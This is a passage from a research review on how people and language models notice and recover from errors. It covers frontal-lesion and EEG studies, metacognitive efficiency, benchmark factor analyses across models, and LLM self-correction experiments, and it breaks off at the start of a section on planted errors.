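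Shallice and Cipolotti suggest that the right side of the brain detects errors and, in a lower region, produces new strategies, while the left side selects and carries out the steps of a plan. This would put noticing and replanning closer to each other than either is to carrying out the plan. But they add that researchers don't yet know whether the lower right region creates the new strategy or recognises that the old one is inadequate. The Hayling test can't distinguish between these, because failing at either one leads to the same wrong answers.

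### Why the dissociations are weaker than they look

The three patients who failed the errands but did well on intelligence tests don't show that the abilities are separate, since the errands may be harder. Some executive tests are too easy to detect a mild injury. Roca, Parr and colleagues used one in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, in which people had to tap once when the examiner tapped twice, and twice when the examiner tapped once. Healthy people averaged 3.00 out of 3 and patients 2.90. Because nearly everyone scored at the top of the scale, the result is weak evidence about whether the injury spared the ability.

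A double dissociation, in which two groups show opposite patterns of impairment, would answer that objection. Shallice and Cipolotti cite one among patients with frontal damage. Patients with damage to area 10 were more impaired at multitasking than the others but less impaired at abstract reasoning and at holding back responses. This is the right kind of evidence for separate abilities, but with only seven patients in one group and eight in the other, one or two unusual people could have produced much of the difference.

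Research on inhibition shows how small patient groups can mislead. Aron and colleagues studied 17 patients with damage to the right frontal lobe and concluded that a region there stops unwanted responses. They tested no patients with left frontal damage on that task. Picton and colleagues used a different stopping task with 43 patients and found the critical area on the left. Four patients with damage there responded wrongly on 30% of the trials that called for no response. Thirteen patients with damage on the lower right did so on 12%, which was not reliably worse than the 8% for healthy people. The two tasks differ and may require different abilities, but the finding about the left side is also fragile because it rests on four people.

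Studies of larger groups have other problems. Strokes tend to damage the area supplied by one artery, so they often injure neighbouring regions together, and researchers can link an ability to the wrong region. Patients also differ in age, education and the size of their injuries. These problems make it risky to assign an ability to a precise spot. They matter less for the broader conclusion that frontal injuries impair people in different ways, since many studies of different kinds of patients support it.

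### One network for many hard tasks

The neuroscientist John Duncan takes the opposite view from Stuss and Alexander. Brain scans show that many kinds of difficult task, from perception to memory, activate much the same regions of the frontal and parietal lobes (the parietal lobes lie towards the top and back of the brain). Duncan calls these regions the multiple-demand network. In monkeys, cells in the corresponding regions respond to different information depending on what the task requires. Duncan proposes that the network holds a working model of the task, with its facts, rules and goals, and uses it to direct the rest of the brain. On this view, fluid intelligence largely reflects how well the network does this.

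Duncan's explanation of failed plans centres on goal neglect. *Binet's Error* describes a test of it. Pairs of letters and digits flash up quickly, and participants read out only the letters on one side, changing sides when a certain symbol appears. The researchers check beforehand that everyone understands and remembers the instructions, yet people often fail to follow them. In Duncan's account, a rule that is missing from a person's mental model of the task no longer guides behaviour, even if the person can still recite it. Friedman and Robbins report that Duncan's group also found goal neglect in people with head injuries whose scores on different frontal tests barely correlated. A shared weakness can therefore underlie scores that look unrelated.

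Roca, Duncan and colleagues tested how much of the impairment after frontal injury is explained by lower fluid intelligence. They compared 44 patients with 33 healthy people. The patients averaged 91 on a test of fluid intelligence, and the healthy group averaged 104. On a card-sorting test, the patients made an average of 12.9 errors and the healthy group 8.0. After the researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence, the groups no longer differed reliably in card sorting. The same was true of a fluency test, in which people list words that begin with a given letter, though the adjusted difference was closer to significance.

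The Hotel Task gave a different result. In this version of the Six Elements Test, people have 15 minutes to try five hotel jobs, such as sorting coins and looking up telephone numbers, and should ideally spend three minutes on each. In a smaller experiment, 21 patients missed this ideal by a total of 585 seconds on average, compared with 319 seconds for 25 healthy people. Fluid intelligence correlated with the score at only 0.25. After adjustment for fluid intelligence, the patients still did clearly worse on this task and on four other tests, including the Hayling.

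Roca and colleagues also considered whether fluid intelligence might just be an average of separate abilities. If there are two, a patient who has lost ten points on one must score ten points higher than a healthy person on the other to have the same average. Patients should then beat healthy people of equal intelligence on whatever the injury spared, but they did not. With eleven abilities, however, the expected advantage would be only one point on each of the other ten, and they accept that existing tests might miss it. The result fits a single capacity without ruling out a collection of smaller ones.

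Other evidence for the network is mixed. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* reports that patients' problems with fluency remained after adjustment for fluid intelligence, contrary to Roca and colleagues' finding. In *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*, Woolgar, Parr and colleagues studied 80 patients and found that those with more damage to the network had lower fluid intelligence. But Shallice and Cipolotti point out that among the 44 with purely frontal injuries, the link was no longer significant once the analysis adjusted for damage outside the network.

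Researchers disagree about which side of the brain matters. In *An integrative architecture for general intelligence and executive function*, Barbey, Colom and colleagues studied 182 patients and linked general intelligence and executive function to a network mostly on the left. Cipolotti's group later traced poor fluid intelligence largely to the right frontal lobe, according to Neuroscience News' *Brain Area Necessary for Fluid Intelligence Identified*. The choice of test may explain some of the disagreement, since Barbey and colleagues used a broad intelligence scale that includes verbal questions.

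### Why lifelike tasks go wrong

Roca and colleagues suspected that failure on the Hotel Task is explained by a second shared ability rather than fluid intelligence, perhaps the ability to step back from one activity and see the wider situation. The patients with the largest problems that fluid intelligence didn't explain tended to have damage at the front of the right frontal lobe.

In *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2021) gave 32 patients a shorter Hotel Task, a set of questions about everyday predicaments, and a task that required them to switch activities after a long or short spell on one. Damage to the multiple-demand network predicted lower fluid intelligence (a correlation of 0.53) but did not reliably predict performance on the three lifelike tests. The patients with the worst unexplained problems had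 injuries scattered across the brain. Only one of the ten correlations between scores from different parts of the battery was significant.

Smith and colleagues therefore doubt that there is a special ability for managing complex situations. They suggest that lifelike tasks need many processes to work together, so an injury that impairs any of them can lower performance. A person might do badly on the hotel jobs because of slow reading, a poor sense of time or a forgotten rule. This explanation fits the scattered injuries better than a second shared ability does. The low correlations are weaker evidence, because the study was small and scored the Hotel Task on a single attempt.

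Under both explanations, a patient with good fluid intelligence can still fail at a morning's errands, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the claim that noticing errors and replanning are one general capacity. We can't tell from either explanation whether such a patient fails to notice the problem or fails to act on it. The Hotel Task could help separate these two failures, because people have to uncover the clock or turn it round to see the time. A patient who never checks the clock has a different problem from one who sees that the first job has taken eight minutes and carries on sorting.

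## How people notice their own errors

The Hotel Task can show that someone spent too long on one job, but not whether or when they realised it. To study that moment, psychologists use much simpler tasks in which people quickly press buttons hundreds of times and sometimes press the wrong one. The brain responds to such a slip within a tenth of a second. People with a strong response in one task tend to have a strong response in similar tasks, but the strength of the response poorly predicts what they do next.

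### What happens after a slip

In the flanker task, five arrowheads appear for a fifth of a second, and the person presses the left or right button to match the middle one. On half the trials the outer arrowheads point the other way, and people in a hurry often respond to those instead. They can usually tell that they have made an error, because they saw the right answer and only needed a little longer to act on it.

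Electrodes on the scalp pick up two responses to the slip. The voltage over the front and middle of the head dips within about 100 milliseconds. This dip, the error-related negativity, probably comes from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Researchers still disagree about whether it reflects a conflict between the two possible button presses or a learning signal that things went worse than expected. The voltage further back on the head rises between 200 and 500 milliseconds after the slip. This rise, the error positivity, tends to be larger when people are aware of their mistake.

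People also respond more slowly on the trial after an error, which psychologists call post-error slowing. *Optimizing assessments of post-error slowing* (Schroder, Nickels and colleagues, 2020) measured it in 61 adults. Responses after an error were only 10 milliseconds slower than responses after a correct trial. But people tend to speed up just before an error, and responses after an error were 35 milliseconds slower than responses on the trial before it.

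It isn't clear that slowing down after an error helps. It may be a deliberate increase in caution or a reaction to something surprising. Schroder and colleagues found that people were slightly less accurate after an error (91%) than after a correct response (93%). *Differentiating electrophysiological indices of internal and external performance monitoring*, a study of 128 people, found a much larger gap, 84% against 94%. Slowing may still help, since people make most of their errors when their attention has lapsed, and they might have done even worse if they hadn't slowed down.

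### Do the same people respond strongly in every task?

Riesel, Weinberg and colleagues (2013), in *The ERN is the ERN is the ERN?*, gave 43 students the flanker task, a Stroop task and a go/no-go task. A smaller dip in voltage also follows correct responses, so they scored each brain response both as it stood and after subtracting its counterpart on correct trials. Slate, Schroder and colleagues (2017), in *Convergent Validity of ERN and Pe Across Flanker and Go/No-Go Tasks*, made the same comparison for two of the tasks. The correlations between tasks were:

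| Measure | Riesel and colleagues, three pairs of tasks | Slate and colleagues, one pair |
|---|---|---|
| Error-related negativity | 0.33–0.43 | 0.66 |
| The same, minus correct trials | about 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Error positivity | 0.37–0.49 | 0.47 |
| The same, minus correct trials | 0.30–0.37 | 0.45 |

The figure of 0.65 is high given that the reliability of those scores within a single task was only 0.64 to 0.76. It suggested that the three tasks measured nearly the same thing. Clayson, Mcdonald and colleagues repeated the study with 182 people in *Registered replication report of the construct validity of the error-related negativity (ERN)*. This time, the subtracted error-related negativity, which had done best in 2013, did not correlate across tasks. The unsubtracted version still did, as did both versions of the error positivity.

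Differences in head anatomy make all of a person's brain signals look larger or smaller, and Riesel and colleagues subtracted the signal on correct trials partly to remove this effect. The unsubtracted dip may therefore correlate across tasks for reasons unrelated to errors. Clayson and colleagues also failed to show that the dip was distinct from the brain's early response to seeing something. The error positivity is better evidence of a shared process because it correlated across tasks even after the subtraction.

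All three tasks involve pressing buttons in response to simple pictures or words. *Twisting tongues to test for conflict-monitoring in speech production* compared the flanker task with a less similar task, reciting tongue twisters. The error-related negativities in the two tasks correlated at −0.17, which is no evidence of a shared ability. This is only one result, but it gives a reason not to assume that the correlations among button-pressing tasks extend to other kinds of error.

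There is less evidence on whether slowing after errors is general. *Context Specificity of Post-Error and Post-Conflict Cognitive Control Adjustments* found a correlation of 0.46 among 43 people between slowing on trials where the task changed and slowing on trials where it stayed the same, but both kinds of trial were part of a single experiment.

### Do the three responses go together?

If one error-handling system produced all three responses, people with a larger error-related negativity should also have a larger error positivity and slow down more after errors. Riesel and colleagues found that the two brain responses were unrelated within each task after subtracting the responses on correct trials (correlations from −0.07 to 0.18). Neither was reliably related to slowing. Schroder and colleagues found that slowing correlated weakly with the error positivity (0.26) but not with the error-related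 negativity.

Poor measurement explains some of this. Slowing, like the Stroop score, is a difference between two reaction times, and its reliability in the study by Schroder and colleagues was only 0.28 to 0.63, depending on how it was calculated.

Schroder and colleagues also describe a 2015 meta-analysis by Cavanagh and Shackman. Across 20 studies, people with a larger error-related negativity did not reliably slow down more (a correlation of 0.19). Across five studies that compared trials within the same person, a larger dip did go with a slower next response (0.52), although these studies mostly measured the speed of that response rather than the slowing itself. Both results could be right, because the dip might help a person adjust from one moment to the next without being larger in people who are better at adjusting. Meyer and Hajcak, in *A review examining the relationship between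 individual differences in the error-related negativity*, use typing to show how a pattern within one person can differ from the pattern across people. Anyone who types faster than usual makes more mistakes, yet fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they are more skilled.

A larger dip may not mean better noticing. Meyer and Hajcak count more than 50 studies in which anxious people had larger dips, so the dip may partly reflect how much a person minds making errors. But Clayson and colleagues found no link between the dip and symptoms such as anxiety in their sample. Fourteen studies found a smaller dip in people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, which involves difficulty with executive function, but 11 did not.

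### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Many errors are harder to notice than a wrong button press because the person never knew the right answer. Researchers study these errors by asking people to rate their confidence after each answer. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well that confidence separates a person's right answers from their wrong ones. It differs from metacognitive bias, the general tendency to feel confident. Someone who feels certain of every answer has no metacognitive sensitivity.

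Sensitivity also depends on how good people are at the task itself. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each look briefly at two circles of dots, choose the one with more dots, and say whether they feel confident. Each glance gives them an impression of which circle has more, blurred by random noise. Ana and Ben choose whichever circle the impression favours and feel confident if the impression is stronger than one standard deviation of the noise. They follow the same rule, but Ben has better eyesight. Cara sees as well as Ben but is worse at judging her own answers.

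| | Right answers | Confident when right | Confident when wrong | *d′* | meta-*d′* | meta-*d′* / *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 69% | 45% | 22% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 84% | 59% | 14% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Cara | 84% | 45% | 22% | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Here *d′* measures how well a person tells the two possibilities apart:

*d′* = *z*(share of "left" answers when left has more) − *z*(share of "left" answers when right has more)

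The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. Ben says "left" 84% of the time when left is correct and 16% of the time when it isn't, so his *d′* is *z*(0.84) − *z*(0.16) = 1 − (−1) = 2. Meta-*d′* is the *d′* that would produce a person's pattern of confidence if the person used every impression perfectly. Metacognitive efficiency is meta-*d′* divided by *d′*.

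Ana and Ben are equally good at judging their own answers. Ben looks much better in the confidence columns because he has clearer impressions to judge from. Cara's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as Ana's does, but it should do better given Cara's eyesight. The ratio also doesn't measure bias. If Ana halved the strength of impression she needs to feel confident, she would be confident in 72% of her right answers and 51% of her wrong ones, and her efficiency would still be 1.

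Without this adjustment, a correlation between two tasks could simply mean that people who are good at one task are good at the other.

### Is metacognitive sensitivity general?

The early results conflicted. *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks* (Song, Kanai and colleagues, 2011) found that people who were good at judging their own answers in one visual task were also good at it in another, even though their accuracy in the two tasks was not correlated. A 2018 review by Rouault and colleagues found that this ability was correlated across perceptual tasks, but that the evidence for a correlation between perception and memory was unclear.

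Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) point out in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* that the earlier studies had only 23 to 52 participants each and often compared tasks with different formats. They gave 181 young adults four tasks in the same format, with two possible answers and a confidence rating from 0% to 100%. Two of the tasks tested memory for pairs of words and general knowledge. In the third, people judged which of two circles had more dots. In the fourth, an executive task, they saw a string such as "7A5N2" for a second and had to add up the numbers and remember the letters.

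The correlations between tasks were:

| Pair of tasks | Average confidence | Efficiency, simple correlation | Efficiency, statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs and dots | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Word pairs and knowledge | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Word pairs and executive | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Dots and knowledge | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Dots and executive | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Knowledge and executive | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.41 |

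The last two columns use the same answers from the same people. Each task had only 40 questions, which is too few to measure one person's efficiency well, and the model allows for that uncertainty. When Mazancieux and colleagues simulated data with known correlations, the model's estimates were closer to the true values than the simple method's were, so the simple correlations are probably too low. But the model's estimates are imprecise, and the correlation between dots and knowledge could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.94. The researchers also chose the model after collecting the data, replacing a registered plan that didn't adjust for accuracy.

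A larger study gives weaker support for a single capacity. *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population* compared two tasks in 473 people. Average confidence correlated at 0.52 between the tasks, but efficiency at only 0.09. The difference may be partly because average confidence is easier to measure accurately. Two other studies fall in between. In *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types*, efficiency in short-term memory and vision correlated at 0.31 among 100 people when both tasks offered two choices. *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence* reports a correlation of 0.37 between a memory task and reversal learning, in which people have to notice when a previously rewarded choice stops being rewarded.

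The evidence therefore supports a shared but probably modest ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The tendency to feel confident carries over between tasks more clearly, but it doesn't help people find errors, because someone who is unsure of everything will doubt their correct answers as much as their mistakes.

The correlations don't follow the obvious boundaries between domains either. The two memory tasks, word pairs and general knowledge, correlated less strongly with each other than general knowledge did with dots. Mazancieux and colleagues suggest that people judge their answers partly by how hard the question looks. That works for dots, where people can see when a difference is small, and for general knowledge, where they can guess which facts are obscure, but less well for remembering arbitrary pairs of words. If this is right, the skill shared across tasks may be estimating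 difficulty more than detecting errors.

Brain studies also suggest a mixture. *Metacognition* describes a meta-analysis of 47 imaging studies that found some regions involved in confidence about both decisions and memories, and others involved in confidence about only one. Mazancieux and colleagues cite a study in which damage to the very front of the brain made people worse at judging their answers in a visual task but not in a memory task. *Thinking about thinking* notes that even when people's scores in two domains correlate, the scores can be related to the structure of different brain regions.

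### People catch errors they think are someone else's

How well people notice an error also depends on whose error they think it is. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) gave 237 people five short logic problems, each with five possible answers, and asked them to explain their choices. The participants then saw the problems again, each with an answer and explanation attributed to another participant, and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers presented the person's own answer and explanation as someone else's, and told the person that they had originally given a different answer.

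About half the participants later said they had noticed the swap, in which their own argument was presented as a stranger's. Among those who hadn't noticed, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of the arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones, so they were not dismissing every argument they thought came from a stranger. The share of them with the right answer rose from 41% to 62%.

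A second experiment, with 174 people, tested whether participants would have found the flaws anyway by thinking again. They gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change their answer. Writing the argument did not help those who later missed the swap tell right answers from wrong ones. They abandoned 24% of their right answers and 20% of their wrong ones. When the same people saw their arguments presented as someone else's, they rejected 43% of the arguments for right answers and 69% of those for wrong ones.

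Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests that the people who missed the swap just weren't paying much attention. They had done worse on the problem, and the analysis left out those who noticed, so the exact percentages may not apply to careful reasoners. But inattention alone wouldn't explain why people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones when they thought the arguments were someone else's. They could find many of the flaws but had not looked for them in their own work. Similarly, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma rejected wrong answers it was given more readily than its own wrong answers.

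This makes scores for noticing errors harder to interpret. Someone may be excellent at checking a colleague's work but poor at checking their own, even though they bring the same knowledge and reasoning skill to both.

### From a wrong button to a failing plan

Suppose someone plans to repaint a five-room flat in a week and has finished one room by Wednesday night. Unlike someone who presses the wrong button, the painter did what they meant to do, but it isn't working. A brain response in the first half second after an action can't reveal this, so the painter has to think of comparing their progress with the schedule, then judge whether the remaining rooms will go faster.

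The studies of slips therefore bear very little on whether people notice that a long plan is failing. This is also true of the few that measure performance outside the laboratory. Meyer and Hajcak describe a study of only 31 students, in which those with a larger error-related negativity had better academic results, but a study of 113 young children found no link between error-related negativity and reading or mathematics.

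Confidence in answers is more relevant, because the painter, like someone answering a quiz, doesn't know the truth and has to judge from incomplete evidence. But in these experiments people rate one answer at a time, seconds after giving it. *Measuring human metacognition in GPT-assisted cognition* distinguishes such judgements from people's beliefs about their performance over longer periods, and notes that the judgements may contribute to those beliefs. The experimenter also asks for a rating every time, whereas the painter, like the patients on their errands in London, has to remember to check.

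The experiments by Trouche and colleagues come closest to the painter's situation in one respect, because their participants had already committed to an answer and given reasons for it. If people treat their plans as they treat their arguments, the painter may find reasons to think Thursday will go better, while a friend who visits on Wednesday evening sees at once that the flat won't be finished.

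## How test scores correlate across language models

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and a single factor accounts for more of the differences between models than between people. This is partly because the comparisons include both large, recent models and small, old ones. The benchmarks also barely test recovery from mistakes, so even a strong general factor may not include that ability.

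### Models in place of people

Researchers apply factor analysis to language models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. The first results conflicted. Kearns describes a 2023 study in which Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models' scores on 34 tasks and found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, but this three-factor structure fitted the data poorly. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models and found one factor behind every benchmark, which accounted for about 66% of the variation, and another for literacy and knowledge. They couldn't fit the separate abilities that a leading theory of human intelligence proposes.

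*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found only one factor larger than random data would produce. This factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores, which corresponds to a typical loading of about 0.87 and so to a typical correlation between benchmarks of about 0.75. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the usual share for people at 40% to 60%.

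Benchmark scores seem to correlate only slightly less across subjects than within them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. However, a dominant factor doesn't show that the tests were varied. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models only on creativity, in six domains, and one factor accounted for 82% of the variation.

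There are also signs of smaller factors. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variation, but that up to three factors were larger than chance would produce. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second component, on which models score high if they are good at agent tasks but weak at vision and mathematics. Its size was on the borderline of what random data would produce, but if it is real, being a good agent is partly separate from being generally capable.

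### Card sorting

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* also gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology, including the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the sorting rule changes without warning. The researchers gave the models a record of all their earlier moves, so the models didn't have to remember them.

When the cards were described in words, the best models matched or beat a group of 11 people. When the cards were pictures, the weaker models often had more trouble sticking to the right rule than finding it. They made most of their errors after finding it, when they either drifted away from it or went back to a rule that the feedback had already shown to be wrong.

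The combined score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, which suggests that the general factor extends to these tests. But card sorting correlated at only 0.24 with another test of switching between tasks. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.76, so the two tests might measure similar abilities or quite different ones.

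### Size, date and near-copies

Scores on two tests can correlate across language models because larger models do better on both. Researchers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Age has the same effect when a teacher tests children aged five to fifteen. Reading ability and running speed will correlate strongly, because older children are better at both, but among ten-year-olds the two may hardly correlate. The correlation across all ages correctly predicts that a child will get better at both with age, but it doesn't mean that reading lessons will make the child run faster.

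Kearns examined 19 reasoning tasks from one public leaderboard. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after adjusting for model size. Much of the correlation remains among models of equal size. The rest is not necessarily spurious, because if larger models reason better, adjusting for size removes some of the ability that the tests are supposed to measure.

Kearns then built model size into the factor analysis. In the ordinary analysis, one factor had accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks share, but the new analysis produced two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 36%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for size. The comparison doesn't establish that, because the new analysis also converted the scores to a scale that stretches out differences near the top and bottom. When Kearns converted the scores without building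 in size, the factors were almost the same, at 41% and 37%. The conversion seems to have split the dominant factor, rather than the treatment of size. The new factors could also correlate with each other, so a general factor could still underlie them.

Release date causes a similar problem, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks whose results span many years correlate more strongly for this reason. Krakauer measured the effect using 19 models scored on the same five benchmarks. The largest component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores before subtracting each benchmark's upward trend over time, and 77% after. A general factor therefore exists even among models of the same age.

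Krakauer also argues that the general factor has been weakening as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released since September 2024. But the later group contains only four models. Random scores for four models on four tests would give the largest component a share of roughly 60%, so the 64% figure can't show how strong the factor now is.

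Krakauer also argues for specialisation on the grounds that the benchmarks correlate negatively, at −0.24 on average, once the general component is removed. This is mostly a result of the removal itself. Removing a component that five tests share equally leaves remainders that add up to zero for each model, and such remainders correlate at about −0.25 even if they are pure noise. However, competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and short programming problems at 0.53. These exceptions suggest that there are narrower abilities underneath the general one.

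Models may also resemble each other because of how developers make them. Developers train most models on overlapping collections of internet text and tune them for the same well-known benchmarks. Many models are also near-copies of one another. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and kept 591, largely to remove duplicates. Twenty variants of one model have much the same strengths and weaknesses, so counting them as twenty separate cases makes the results look more certain than they are.

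Even a correlation that survived all these corrections could arise without a single ability, as correlations can in people. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) make this point about language models in *On the Measure of a Model*.

### Predicting how well agents do

Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) found in *APTBench* that ordinary tests are poor predictors of how well a model works as an agent, though they should be good ones if a single factor explains most benchmark scores. They compared about a dozen models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming with their scores on agent benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes real software bugs. Most correlations were weak, and most were negative. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on a test of general knowledge differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

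The narrow range of those knowledge scores weakens the evidence. If two tests correlate at 0.8 across all models, the correlation falls to about 0.32 among models whose scores on the first test have only a quarter of the usual spread. With only a dozen such models, chance could easily make it negative. Qin and colleagues also took each model's ordinary scores from before its final stages of training and its agent scores from after them. Differences between models in that later training would weaken the correlation further.

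In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) got much better predictions by choosing individual questions instead of using whole benchmarks. They selected 100 questions for each of four agent benchmarks from a pool of nearly 60,000 in 19 ordinary benchmarks. To test the method, they predicted each of their 14 models' scores with questions chosen using only the other 13 models. The predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average, and the predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.81.

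These results are compatible with those of Qin and colleagues. A benchmark average includes many questions that every strong model gets right, which don't help tell those models apart. The selected questions do separate them, although it isn't obvious that they test the skills agents use. SWE-bench Verified involves only text and code, yet 65 of the 100 questions selected to predict scores on it came from benchmarks of image understanding. The selected questions probably predict those scores because they distinguish generally strong models from weaker ones, which would support a broad general factor.

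Song and colleagues labelled each benchmark with the abilities it requires. About 12% of the available questions came from benchmarks labelled with error recovery, but for three of the four agent benchmarks, only two or three of the 100 selected questions did. Recovery may rise and fall with general capability, so that testing it separately adds nothing, or agents may succeed on the agent benchmarks mainly by avoiding errors. The labels are too coarse to distinguish these explanations because they apply to whole benchmarks, and the two labelled with error recovery consist of programming and debugging problems.

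### Planning in capability profiles

A model's average score can hide a weakness in planning. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) tried to measure such weaknesses in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They had two language models rate about 19,500 benchmark questions from 0 to 5 on how much each one demands of various abilities. They then used each AI system's right and wrong answers to estimate how much demand it could handle on each of eight dimensions.

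All six systems tested had similar profiles. They were strongest in knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in action planning, instrumental reasoning and keeping track of objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly two levels of demand ahead of the next-best system on planning, while the systems differed much less in knowledge and language. Planning can apparently improve a good deal without a matching improvement in knowledge, which counts against treating all of a model's abilities as a single ability.

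This evidence is suggestive at most. The six systems came from two companies, and most were small or older models, so planning may no longer be such a weakness. The researchers defined the levels separately for each ability, so level 3 for planning may not be as hard as level 3 for language. The systems correctly answered 57% of the questions that involve planning and 59% of those that involve language, so the large gap between the two abilities depends on the ratings and the statistical model.

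Prunty and colleagues had to drop two abilities because the raters hardly agreed on which questions required them. One was attention and inhibitory control, and the other was prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. The patients who failed their errands in London had trouble with prospective memory.

### The missing study

No published study appears to correlate error-recovery scores from several domains across a large set of models. The closest evidence comes from two of the multiple-choice tests that Qin and colleagues built from records of agents' and programmers' work. In one, the model chooses the fix for a software setup error. In the other, it chooses the next step in a web search, given the results so far. Scores on the two tests correlate at 0.87 across the 14 models with published scores, and at 0.64 without the three smallest models. The remaining correlation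 suggests that the two skills have something in common beyond the difference between the smallest models and the rest, but neither test requires a model to notice its own mistakes.

*SecondChance* (2026) tests recovery more directly, in simulated customer service, tool use and everyday apps. In all three settings, two medium-sized models given a plan completed more recoveries than three larger ones. This hints at an ability that carries over between domains and isn't simply a result of size. The models that corrected the most errors were not the ones that recovered completely most often, but this is only weak evidence for separate components because complete recoveries were rare. In customer service, one model corrected ten errors in 38 runs and never recovered completely, while another corrected three and recovered completely twice, so the gap in complete recoveries was only two runs and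 could easily be luck.

Within a single task, recovery seems to depend on the type of error. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents recovered from 57% of later errors overall, but from 76% of those that were the same type as an earlier error. Some types may simply be easier to fix.

A better study would test detection, localisation, correction and replanning in at least three domains, such as code, web tasks and office records, with two tests of each skill in each domain, for a total of at least 24 tests. Every agent should face the same planted errors, mixed with correct work so that an agent gains nothing by always reporting an error. Each agent should also do versions of the tasks in which nothing goes wrong. Otherwise an agent that is good at web tasks in general will look good at recovering from errors on the web.

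The study would need far more runs and models than existing studies have used. If agents recover about half the time, and their true recovery rates have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the scores would have a reliability of only 0.60 with 38 runs per agent, but 0.89 with 200. An observed correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% confidence interval of −0.41 to 0.78 with ten models, but 0.11 to 0.47 with 100. The 100 models would have to come from many developers, because near-copies add little information.

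The most useful comparison would be between models of similar size and age that do equally well when nothing goes wrong. If the models that recover best from errors in coding tasks also recover best in web tasks, they probably share a recovery skill that is distinct from general capability. If recovery in the two domains is uncorrelated among these models, it may still improve in both as models become more capable, but there would be little reason to attribute that to a separate, general recovery skill.

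## Experiments that plant errors in a model's work

Trouche and colleagues showed people their own arguments as if they were someone else's. Researchers can run a similar test on language models by inserting an error into a model's own text and, for comparison, presenting the same error as someone else's. Most models without special training in reasoning correct the error far more often when it is presented as someone else's, and adding the word "Wait" removes most of the difference. This suggests that the models can correct many of the errors they leave in their own text but don't check for them. Internal signals that prompt a model to recheck its work seem to carry over between tasks better than internal signals of whether an answer is wrong.

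### Asking models to review their answers

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether models can correct their own output without any outside signal that the output is wrong, which is called intrinsic self-correction. They asked each model to answer a question, review the answer for problems and then answer again. The revised answers were less accurate. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. On common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 76% to 38% after one review.

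The models could fix some of their errors. When Huang and colleagues used the answer key to stop a model from revising answers that were already right, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose to 97.5%. Without the key, it lost more right answers than it gained. If a model gets a share *a* of its answers right, fixes a share *f* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *s* of the right ones, a review changes its accuracy by

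(1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × *s*

GPT-4 started with 4.5% of its answers wrong. With the answer key, it fixed four in nine of them, which raised its accuracy by two percentage points. Changing 2.1% of its right answers to wrong ones would cancel that gain. So a review helps a strong model only if the model very rarely rejects a right answer.

Reasoning models do much of their reviewing before they give a first answer, because developers train them to write out long working, which often includes rechecks and changes of approach. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary ones on problems where their working contained at least one detected failure. On benchmarks that reward step-by-step work, such as visual puzzles, the reasoning models still reached the right answer two to three times as often as the ordinary ones. On LogiQA2, a test of logic, the ordinary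 models recovered more often. On two benchmarks that combine text and images, the reasoning models did better mainly because they made fewer errors, and they recovered at about the same rate as the ordinary models.

But the models in that comparison met different errors, a problem that planted errors avoid.

### The same error in two places

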